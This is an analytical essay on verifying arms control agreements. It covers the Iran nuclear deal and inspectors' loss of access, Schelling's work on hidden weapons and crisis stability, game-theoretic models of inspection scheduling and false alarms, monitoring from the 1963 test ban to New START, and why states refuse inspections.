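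- Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them, all of an old design, for ten years.
- It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years.
- It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this material, also for fifteen years, which was less than a third of what it would have needed to make one bomb.

Opponents objected that the limits would expire. President Obama conceded in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year, with better centrifuges, the breakout time could shrink almost to zero. Opponents also pointed out that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use the plants that inspectors were watching. If Iran built a secret plant, a breakout might go undetected until the year was nearly over. And a year of warning would be useful only if other governments were prepared to act in that time.

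The agreement broke down in a way that none of these objections describes. The United States withdrew in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021. In 2023, a senior American defence official estimated that Iran could produce bomb-grade uranium for one weapon in about 12 days. The agreement had given the other parties about a year to respond to Iranian cheating, but it gave Iran no similar protection against an American withdrawal. Iran responded to the withdrawal by expanding enrichment until little of that year was left.

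Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and a wider war began in February 2026. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that, according to people familiar with American intelligence, before the 2025 strikes Iran could have built a complete bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes, the estimate rose to between nine months and a year, and it had not changed by May 2026. These figures include the time needed to build the weapon, so they are not comparable with the one-year target of 2015.

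The strikes seem to have lengthened the breakout time, but they also led to a much longer response lag. A nine-month breakout time offers little safety if nobody can tell whether it has started. Before the attacks, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that, as of November 2026, they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to Ynet, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

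Diplomacy has been slow to restore inspectors' access. European governments brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council only in September 2026, fifteen months after inspectors lost access, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Iran's reply that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised not to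 build nuclear weapons.

### When disarmament makes a small force decisive

Schelling points out in *The strategy of conflict* that allowing two rivals more missiles can make them safer from surprise attack, contrary to the usual view that fewer weapons are safer.

Suppose each missile has a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground, and an attacker fires all its missiles, spread evenly across the victim's. The table shows how many of the victim's missiles survive on average.

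| Missiles allowed to each side | Survivors if the attacker kept to the limit | Survivors if the attacker hid 20 more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 50 | 25 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | about 1 |

If a state needs five surviving missiles to deter an attack, a rival's 20 hidden missiles make no difference at a limit of 100 but are decisive at a limit of 10. This example excludes submarines and other forces that an attacker can't find. A low limit can still be safe if the weapons it permits are hard to destroy.

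If no state had nuclear weapons, any hidden weapon could be decisive. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) asks what would happen if a major war broke out in such a world. States would still know how to make the weapons, and he thinks a government could easily hide the material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. He expects a responsible government to keep some available and assume that others have too. The important question is therefore how many weapons each state could produce, and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first, but a country that had already made them might need only weeks.

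In a serious crisis, each former nuclear power would fear that the others were rearming and would hurry to rearm first. The first to rearm might bomb its rivals' laboratories and stores, or demand that they admit inspectors to dismantle those facilities. Schelling predicts a "nervous world" in which governments would keep plans for rearming, and for attacking each other's facilities, on permanent alert.

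Schelling considers whether the ability to rearm could deter rearming, since each state would know that the others would follow. The delay before the others respond weakens this deterrent. Suppose two states could each rearm in eight weeks, and the second needs three weeks to notice that the first has started and decide to follow. The first then has nuclear weapons three weeks before its rival. If both kept reserves that let them rearm in four weeks, the lead would still be three weeks, and there would be less time to try anything else. Reserves deter only if they could survive an attack during those three weeks. Schelling also suggests that rivals in a crisis might agree to build small arsenals together under the inspectors who had been enforcing the ban, though he says only that this "might, just might" work.

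His argument is about total abolition, but he thinks drastic reductions make sense. He does not calculate whether a nervous world without weapons would be more dangerous than the present one, and he complains that hardly anyone who advocates abolition has done so either.

### When readiness looks like preparation for attack

A government could try to shorten its response lag by keeping its forces ready to strike within minutes. But a rival can't easily tell whether those forces are meant to answer an attack or to begin one.

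Jervis identifies crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first in a crisis, as the main concern of arms-control theory since 1960. If striking first brings a large advantage and war seems likely, even a peaceful state may attack because it thinks it will otherwise be attacked. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 40%. If both sides' forces could survive a first strike, so that the state would lose 90 even if it struck first, the chance would have to exceed 90%.

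Two states' fears of attack can also reinforce each other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could each become more likely to attack because of what the other feared. In the example, a state that sees a 30% chance of attack will wait. If it puts its bombers on alert as a precaution, the rival may do the same, which could raise the first state's estimate above 40%. The usual historical example is the outbreak of the First World War, although Jervis notes that historians dispute whether it fits.

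A passage on the blog Isegoria describes two ways a state can ensure it is able to retaliate. It can rely on radar and satellites for a few minutes' warning and launch its missiles before they are destroyed, or it can put them in submarines and hardened silos, where they would survive an attack that came without warning. The first method shortens the response lag, but a false alarm could start a war. The second is clearly safer for nuclear forces, and it makes it harder for the attacker to win, so the victim can take longer to respond.

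Some proposals would instead slow both sides down, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. Schelling worried in 2009 that this would give an attacker, who could destroy the missile, the warhead or the road between them, more ways to disable a weapon. If inspectors had to visit the storage sites, the sites could not stay secret. And in a crisis, a government that began reuniting warheads and missiles might alarm its rival when both needed to stay calm. He wanted analysts to work out exactly what each side could do, how fast and how visibly, before governments adopted such schemes.

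Some strategists criticized crisis stability because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe. They argued that it could deter a Soviet invasion only if it could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons first. Jervis answers that a conventional war might escalate even if neither side intended it to, so the danger would still deter the Soviet Union. His argument is persuasive for a large invasion, but less so for a small provocation that both sides expect to contain.

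### What happens after detection

In January 1961, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought the debate on arms control had concentrated on how to catch violators and neglected what to do about them. His earlier RAND study of the same problem, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), examined whether a violator's fear of the consequences of detection would outweigh the gains from violating.

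Iklé expected little from world opinion because he thought the public forgot violations too quickly. Economic and political sanctions might deter a cautious government but not an adventurous one. Roberts recounts that Iklé divided military responses into restorative measures, which return the injured state to the position it would have had without the agreement, and punitive measures, which go further. Restorative measures are a weak deterrent because, even if they work, the violator is no worse off than if there had been no treaty. If the injured state never notices the violation or never acts, the violator gains.

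Punitive measures deter better but are harder on the state that imposes them. Iklé wrote that the injured state must be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a fiercer arms race. A violator may doubt that the injured state would accept both. If a violation does 3 units of harm to the victim and an effective response would do it 4, the victim will probably put up with the violation, even if it discovers it a year earlier. A violator can exploit this by keeping each violation too small to be worth answering. A threat to respond is more believable if the injured state would want to carry it out anyway, as with the penance in Farrell and Maskin's model.

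The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows how long the response to a treaty violation can take. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required each country to build any new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction in Siberia, far from the border it faced. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation, but the Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the station and eventually made this a condition for a new treaty on strategic arms, but it neither left the 1972 treaty nor built a similar radar. In September 1989, six years after the discovery, the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the station, and it soon admitted the violation.

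Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator and a critic of arms control, complained that the debate over Soviet violations was full of technical and legal quibbles and distracted Americans from the state of their own military forces after two decades of arms control. Iklé had foreseen that an injured government might hesitate, as the United States did, because it valued some long-term policies more than punishing a breach. Leaving the treaty would have freed the Soviet Union to build the missile defences that the United States wanted to prevent.

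The delay did little harm because an unfinished radar could not defend a country. The Soviet Union would also have needed a large force of interceptors, which would have taken years to build, and satellites would probably have seen them. The same six-year response would have been useless against a violator that could break out within a year.

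## How inspection deters cheating

A quick response deters a state only if the state expects someone to detect its violation. In Fearon's model, the victim always detects a violation after the lag, but real inspectors can check only some places on some days. Game theorists use models called inspection games to study how much this partial checking can achieve.

Suppose a state gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *d* from one that somebody does. The loss comes from the other side's response. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings (1 − *p*)*g* − *pd* on average and complying brings 0, so the state complies if

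*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *d*)

If cheating brings a gain of 1 when undetected and a loss of 4 when detected, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the other side's response is so weak that the loss is only 1, the chance must be at least 50%. Good inspection and a strong response can therefore partly substitute for each other.

### Why both sides act at random

Inspection costs money, so an inspector would rather not visit a state that is certain to comply. In the table below, a visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. A violation lowers it by 10 if the inspector misses the violation and by 4 if the inspector finds it. Each cell gives the state's payoff, then the inspector's.

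| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **State cheats** | −4, −5 | 1, −10 |

If the inspector stays at home, the state cheats. If the state cheats, the inspector is better off visiting. But if the inspector visits, the state is better off complying, and then the inspector can stay at home, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The inspector visits with a probability of one in five, and the state cheats with a probability of one in six.

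Doubling the state's loss from 4 to 8 leaves the cheating at one in six, because the inspector responds to the harsher penalty by cutting visits to 11% to save money.

The inspector can escape this by committing itself in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and is bound by it. If the inspector binds itself to a 21% chance of a visit, the state always complies, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1.67 to 0.21. A treaty can supply the commitment by fixing the number of inspections per year, or by assigning them to an agency with its own budget. The inspector keeps only the time and place secret.

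### Spreading a few inspections over time

A 20% chance of detection each year adds up to 49% over three years, since the violator has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of escaping all three times. But if the violator can break out in one year, detection in the second or third year comes too late. In the previous section's timeline, the government that decided quickly still needed seven months to turn detection into an effective response. To respond before a breakout in month 12, it had to detect the work within five months, and a 20% yearly chance amounts to only about 9% in that time. A breakout is also worth more to the violator. If it brought a gain of 10 instead of 1, the chance of timely detection would have to be 71% to deter it.

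Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, measure an inspection scheme by how long a violation is expected to last. Suppose inspectors check a nuclear site completely at the end of each year and can add one visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without the extra visit, a violation could last 12 months. If the visit always came at midyear, a violation could last six months, whether it began in January or just after the visit. If the inspectors choose among the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively, the violator can expect no more than 5.5 months. Most of the reduction comes from adding the visit, and randomizing its date saves only another half month.

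Surprise is more important when the inspected state can watch the inspectors use up a limited number of visits. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). He considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items from a longer series, such as weapons on an assembly line or earth tremors that might be nuclear tests.

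*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. Suppose a state wants to cheat once during a year, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 4, and an inspector can make one visit in the four quarters. The inspector should visit in each of the first three quarters with a probability of one in eight, and in the last quarter with a probability of five in eight. The last quarter is favored because the visit deters cheating only until it happens, after which the state can cheat safely for the rest of the year.

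| Visits available in four quarters | State's average gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0 |

A second visit removes most of the opportunity to cheat that the first leaves, because the state rarely knows that it is safe in a given quarter. A single visit would be enough if the state could not tell when the inspector had looked, since the inspector could pick each quarter with a probability of 25%, which exceeds the required 20%. This is an argument for sensors that work unseen, which satellites do not always do. Antonia Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, warns that international agencies often buy time on a satellite, and that a state that knows when the satellite will pass overhead can stop the forbidden work until it has gone.

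Von Stengel also allows for several violations, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material that together provide enough for a bomb. The inspector doesn't know how many thefts have already succeeded, but the best inspection schedule is the same whatever the number.

### Spreading inspections over sites

When an inspector has to watch two parties, the best division of effort depends on how much extra effort raises the chance of finding a violation. Suppose the inspector has ten days to spend, and neither party knows in advance where the inspector will go. If five days at a site give a 10% chance of finding a violation and ten days give 50%, dividing the time equally leaves each party facing only a 10% chance. Spending all ten days on one party, chosen by coin toss, leaves each facing 25%, which is enough to deter both. If five days already give 40%, equal division is better. *Efficient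 distributions of arms-control inspection effort* establishes the general rule that an inspector should concentrate on one party at random when returns to effort increase and spread the effort when they diminish.

Avenhaus and Krieger work through a practical case, the storage of spent reactor fuel in Europe. A store may hold 100 sealed casks, each with 19 fuel elements, and a single element contains about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. One broken seal is therefore serious. Inspectors can visit up to three times between the full annual checks and need about five minutes per seal. To keep the expected duration of a violation to six months, they have the following choices:

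| Visits between annual checks | Seals checked per visit | Total seals checked | Time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

One thorough visit involves the fewest checks. But inspectors may have only two or three hours to check seals in a one-day visit, so even the lightest of these schedules would require a longer stay.

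All these calculations assume that the inspector has a complete list of sites to check. These visits cannot detect a violation at a site missing from the list, however the inspector schedules them. Iraq evaded the IAEA's inspections before 1991, and Chayes writes that the agency's later, stronger rules were still not fully adequate for finding undeclared work.

### False alarms and missed violations

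A monitoring system can flag a state that is complying or miss one that is cheating. Suppose it raises an alarm in 90% of the years in which a state cheats and in 5% of the years in which it complies. If states cheat in 20 years out of 1,000, the system detects 18 violations, misses two, and raises 49 false alarms in the other 980 years. Only 27% of its alarms are real, even though both error rates are low.

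If a government ended the agreement at the first alarm, it would have a 40% chance of losing it within ten years even if nobody cheated, but ignoring every alarm would amount to having no monitoring. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter examined this dilemma in a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price may mean that a member has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms can sustain their cartel by starting a price war of limited length whenever the price falls low enough, then cooperating again.

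The same approach works for the two missile-building states. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each state gets 3 a year if both limit their missiles, 1 if both build, and 5 if it alone builds. At a discount rate of 10%, an agreement with perfect monitoring is worth 22 more to each state than both building every year. The table uses the error rates above and assumes that both states start building the year after an alarm.

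| Response to an alarm | Does it deter cheating? | Value of the agreement to each state |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 |
| Both build for one year | No | 0 |
| Both build for two years | Yes | 20.2 |
| Both build for good | Yes | 14.7 |

A punishment of two years of arms building deters cheating and preserves 92% of the agreement's value. Permanent punishment also deters cheating, but false alarms then destroy a third of the value.

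A less sensitive alarm can be even better. If the states accept a 60% chance of detection in return for false alarms in only 1% of years, a two-year penalty is still just enough to deter cheating, and the agreement is worth 21.6. The lower chance of detection leads to no missed violations because the states don't cheat.

If the penalty deters both states from cheating, every alarm is false and both states know it. They will be tempted to forgive, as in Farrell and Maskin's work on renegotiation, but if they always forgive, cheating becomes worthwhile. They can avoid this problem by investigating alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the inspector can always clear up a false alarm, though doing so burdens both sides. A treaty that lets inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event gives governments an alternative to punishing an innocent state or trusting a guilty one, provided the visit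 leaves enough time to respond.

### Four monitoring designs

The 1963 test ban, which forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, did not provide for inspections. Each side could use its own aircraft to look for radioactive debris and its own instruments to detect explosions. A test in the atmosphere was hard to hide and hard to mistake for anything else, so missed violations and false alarms were both rare.

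Underground tests were harder to identify because seismographs could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Dresher's approach gives a rough idea of how much the difference mattered. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occurred each year, ten of them were secret tests, and an inspector who visited the site of a test always found evidence of it. Seven randomly chosen visits would catch at least one test with a probability of 53%, and three visits with a probability of 27%. Either number of visits would deter a state if a 20% chance of detection were enough to deter it. But a state that conducted only one secret test would escape detection with a probability of 93% under seven visits and 97% under three. Chayes thinks the world might have had a ban on all tests if the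 United States had accepted fewer inspections. She may be right, but three visits would have provided little protection if one or two tests could have given the Soviet Union an important advantage.

The 1972 agreements known as SALT I relied on satellites to verify compliance. SIPRI's *Verification* traces the phrase "national technical means of verification" to the treaty on missile defences signed that year. The phrase refers to satellites and other equipment that a state operates without entering another's territory. The two governments promised not to attack each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. According to Chayes, they opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite was due, to show that the declared missiles were still inside.

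This method determined what the agreements could limit. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on a missile or the spare missiles in a warehouse, so the negotiators limited launchers. A standing commission dealt with doubtful cases. In theory it could have identified false alarms, but Chayes, who read its classified minutes, found that during the Reagan years there were mostly accusations and little cooperation. She still thought the commission's greatest value was that it kept the parties talking.

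The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had reversed his country's position on inspections in 1986 and was willing to go further towards inspections on demand than the United States. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The Americans kept inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviets did the same at an American one in Utah.

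A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier because they did not have to count missiles, and a single banned missile was a violation wherever they found it. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. The timing suggests that the inspections had deterred cheating, but they covered declared sites, and Russia could have developed a new missile elsewhere.

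New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and gave each missile an identifying number. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which no satellite could do.

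A few visits can test a large declaration in this way, though they catch most large violations and miss most small ones. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and its rival checks ten of them at random each year. If the state has put extra warheads on 40 missiles, the rival has about a two-thirds chance each year of finding at least one. If it has put them on only four, the chance is about 10%.

### What remained after New START

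The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, long before the treaty ended and after a total of 328 visits. In August 2022, Russia told the United States that it was closing its sites to inspectors, and blamed Western sanctions and travel restrictions, according to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2026). In 2023, Russia also stopped exchanging data. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they were still observing the numerical limits.

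The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Each country still had its satellites, its other intelligence and a separate 1988 agreement on advance notice of missile launches. But the mutual promise not to interfere with satellites or hide weapons from them ended with the treaty. At a summit in November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no treaty talks.

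Satellites can still reveal a new missile field or submarine, which takes years to build. They are much worse at revealing the fastest way to expand an arsenal, which is to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Fox News cites estimates that each country has about 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. The loss of inspection therefore matters most for detecting this faster kind of expansion.

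### How much verification is enough

Verification is the judgment, based on monitoring, of whether a party is complying. No monitoring system can make that judgment certain. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave the Senate a practical standard at its 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. Verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

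What counts as significant depends on the treaty. In the missile example from the previous section, each missile has a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile, and a state needs five survivors to deter an attack. The table shows how many missiles its rival could hide before the survivors fell below five, and how long a secret factory making ten a month would take to build that many.

| Missiles allowed to each side | Hidden missiles the victim can tolerate | Time for the factory to build them |
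|---|---|---|
| 100 | 340 | 34 months |
| 50 | 120 | 12 months |
| 20 | 20 | 2 months |
| 10 | 0 | none |

If the victim needs seven months to respond, the highest limit leaves it 27 months to find the factory, and a limit of 50 leaves it five. Under a limit of 20, it would respond too late even if it found the factory immediately. Monitoring that is more than adequate for a treaty with a high limit can therefore be useless for one with a low limit.

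Critics of Nitze's standard have wanted something closer to certainty. A small violation may be harmless but reveal that the other government does not mean to keep its word. Several small ones can add up, and officials who want to preserve a treaty can always call the latest one insignificant. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said he would seek terms that made ambiguous situations unlikely, though he accepted that some ambiguity would always remain.

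Detecting small violations reliably takes much more inspection than detecting large ones. In a store of 100 casks, inspectors who check 25 seals have a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal if ten are broken. If only one is broken, they must check 95 seals to have the same chance of finding it.

A government can also demand certainty because it doesn't want the treaty. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* reports that during the SALT I talks, President Nixon told his negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The two countries agreed to no ban, and both later deployed such missiles in large numbers. SIPRI concludes that whether verification is adequate is a political judgment,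 and that people with different interests will judge it differently. That is true of the choice of standard, but the table shows that some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many hidden weapons would change the outcome of a war and how fast a rival could build them.

Chayes proposes comparing a treaty with imperfect verification to having no treaty, rather than to one with perfect verification. Without a treaty, a government must still find out what its rival is doing, and has to rely on its own intelligence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials presented satellite images of trucks as evidence of mobile weapons laboratories. UN inspectors, who had been on the ground, turned out to be closer to the truth.

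## Why a state may refuse inspection

An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how well the base is guarded and how many of its permitted missiles work. A rival could use that knowledge in an attack, so a state that intends to comply may still refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on military forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle agree to the outcome their arms race would produce and save the money they would have spent on it. The usual explanation for their failure is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its forces.

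### Players, choices and payoffs

In their model, state A monitors and state B could arm. In each period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share of the benefits in dispute. Conflict here means any costly step A could take to preserve its power, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. Rejecting the offer also leads to conflict.

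After accepting, B may secretly invest in arms at a cost of *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and B can then reveal its new weapons and demand a larger share. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Allowing inspections raises τ, but it may also raise what A would get from a conflict and lower what B would get, because inspectors can find targets and weaknesses.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. It stays closed only to avoid giving A an advantage. Coe and Vaynman point out in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this secrecy does not hide B's intentions, since A knows that B is arming.

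Under a deal, A gives B a larger share in return for not arming. B will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

δ is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth now, *W* is what B would get once armed, and *V* is what B would get if A caught and punished it. *S* is what the two states together save by keeping the deal. The left-hand side is the most that A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that A finds out B is arming. The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. This condition determines the least access that will assure A.

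The deal must also give A at least as much as it could get from a conflict in which it used what its inspectors had learned about B. B will demand at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If these demands add up to more than the total benefit, no division can satisfy both. This condition sets the maximum access B can safely allow.

### Two limits on one scale

Suppose the disputed benefits have a present value of 100 and δ is 0.9, with each period lasting a year. A conflict would leave each state with 45. If B armed first, it would get 85. Trying to arm costs 3 a year and has a 20% chance of success. A has no intelligence of its own, so access can be measured by the yearly chance that inspectors detect a failed attempt.

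If inspectors learn only whether B is arming, B's temptation is 0.18 × 40 − 3, or 4.2. The threatened loss is 9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which reaches 4.2 when τ is one-third. B could get about 49.7 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so a deal can give A at most 50.3. Access becomes unsafe once it raises A's payoff from conflict above 50.3.

The table assumes that A's advantage grows in proportion to access and that B loses whatever A gains.

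| What full access would add to A's return from conflict | Least access that assures A | Most access that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 89% |
| 10 | 44% | 53% |
| 20 | 67% | 27% |

No level of access works in the last row. The two limits cross when full access would add about 11. The limits move toward each other because A demands a larger share when it could profit from attacking, which leaves less to reward B and makes B harder to deter.

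The physical nature of the weapon affects how much access A needs. States produce material for nuclear bombs slowly, in a few large plants. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A ban on this work would need more intrusive inspections than a ban on producing the material, in places that hold more secrets. Access is also riskier for a closed society, which has more to reveal.

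Coe and Vaynman conclude that in the case with no side effects, a deal is always possible, even if B could arm quickly and A would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, a violation would only start the arms race that the states would have run anyway, so A loses nothing by trying the deal. But this holds only if A stays as ready as it would have been without a deal. A state that had closed its weapons factories under a treaty would start the race behind.

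The model also leaves out haggling. A makes an offer and B accepts or rejects it, so the long standoffs in Fearon's theory cannot occur. It can show which deals would last, but not whether the states would agree to one.

### Rare agreements and two periods of rivalry

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Self-enforcing agreements are rarer, because her count includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

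Coe and Vaynman examine negotiations in three settings rather than testing their theory on a count like this: the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share reflects the importance of the cases but doesn't measure how many failures the theory explains, and they chose the cases for variety rather than at random.

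The theory predicts a treaty without inspections where each side's own intelligence is good enough. Between the wars, it was good enough for battleships, which took years to build in open yards. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, and some navies did exceed the limits, but the British Admiralty was confident it would notice a large excess. Aircraft and armies were harder to check, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly.

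Inspection might have solved this problem, as it had in Germany after the First World War. But British leaders feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. If France learned of what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn the state of American defences in the Philippines. The powers limited large warships but not air or land forces.

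Coe and Vaynman found little support in the British and American records they read for another explanation, that governments limited the weapons most useful for attack. Delegates could not agree on which weapons were offensive.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 satellites could count launchers, and the two governments signed SALT I without inspections. This fits the theory, but the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have preserved an American lead. By 1972 it had largely caught up. Because satellites improved over the same years as the terms for the Soviet Union, we cannot separate their effects by comparing the two cases.

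### Khrushchev's objection

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that foreign inspectors would inevitably spy. His government put a more careful version of this argument to the United Nations in 1959. It argued that disarmament required inspectors to enter military sites, but that a rival could use what they saw until disarmament was complete. It proposed increasing inspection in step with disarmament. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) records that Khrushchev was still asking for staged reductions with corresponding verification when he met President Kennedy's disarmament adviser in July 1961.

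The proposal makes sense in the model, because access is less dangerous when there are fewer weapons to target. But it would have given the United States little assurance in the early stages, when the Soviet Union had the most to hide.

American analysts took the objection seriously. In a secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet concern, since inspectors might find targets for a strike on Soviet weapons. American officials had the same fear for their own country. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA had warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal anything but also expose more American secrets.

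Khrushchev may also have had little interest in a treaty. *Breaking with Moscow*, a former Soviet diplomat's memoir excerpted in *Time*, describes the 1959 disarmament plan as a propaganda success that Western leaders recognized as a ploy. The Soviet objection to spying could still have been sincere, but that would not prove that the government would have signed a treaty once the problem was solved.

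### Iraq and the inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. UN inspectors were to check Iraq's declarations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

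Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States needed very intrusive inspections because its intelligence had failed before. Inspectors had learned of much of the biological programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. But the United States was also supporting plots against Saddam. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters.

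To be assured, Washington needed access to at least Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

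The recordings are better evidence of Iraq's motives than the pattern of obstruction. The same office guarded Saddam and hid weapons programmes, so Iraq would have blocked many of the same visits whether it was protecting him or the weapons.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's past deception gave it another reason to resist. Continued denial kept the sanctions in place, but new admissions also made relief unlikely because they proved that Iraq had lied before. Saddam's difficulty in controlling his own officials made the problem worse. A government in this position might hesitate to disclose old programmes even if no inspector were a spy.

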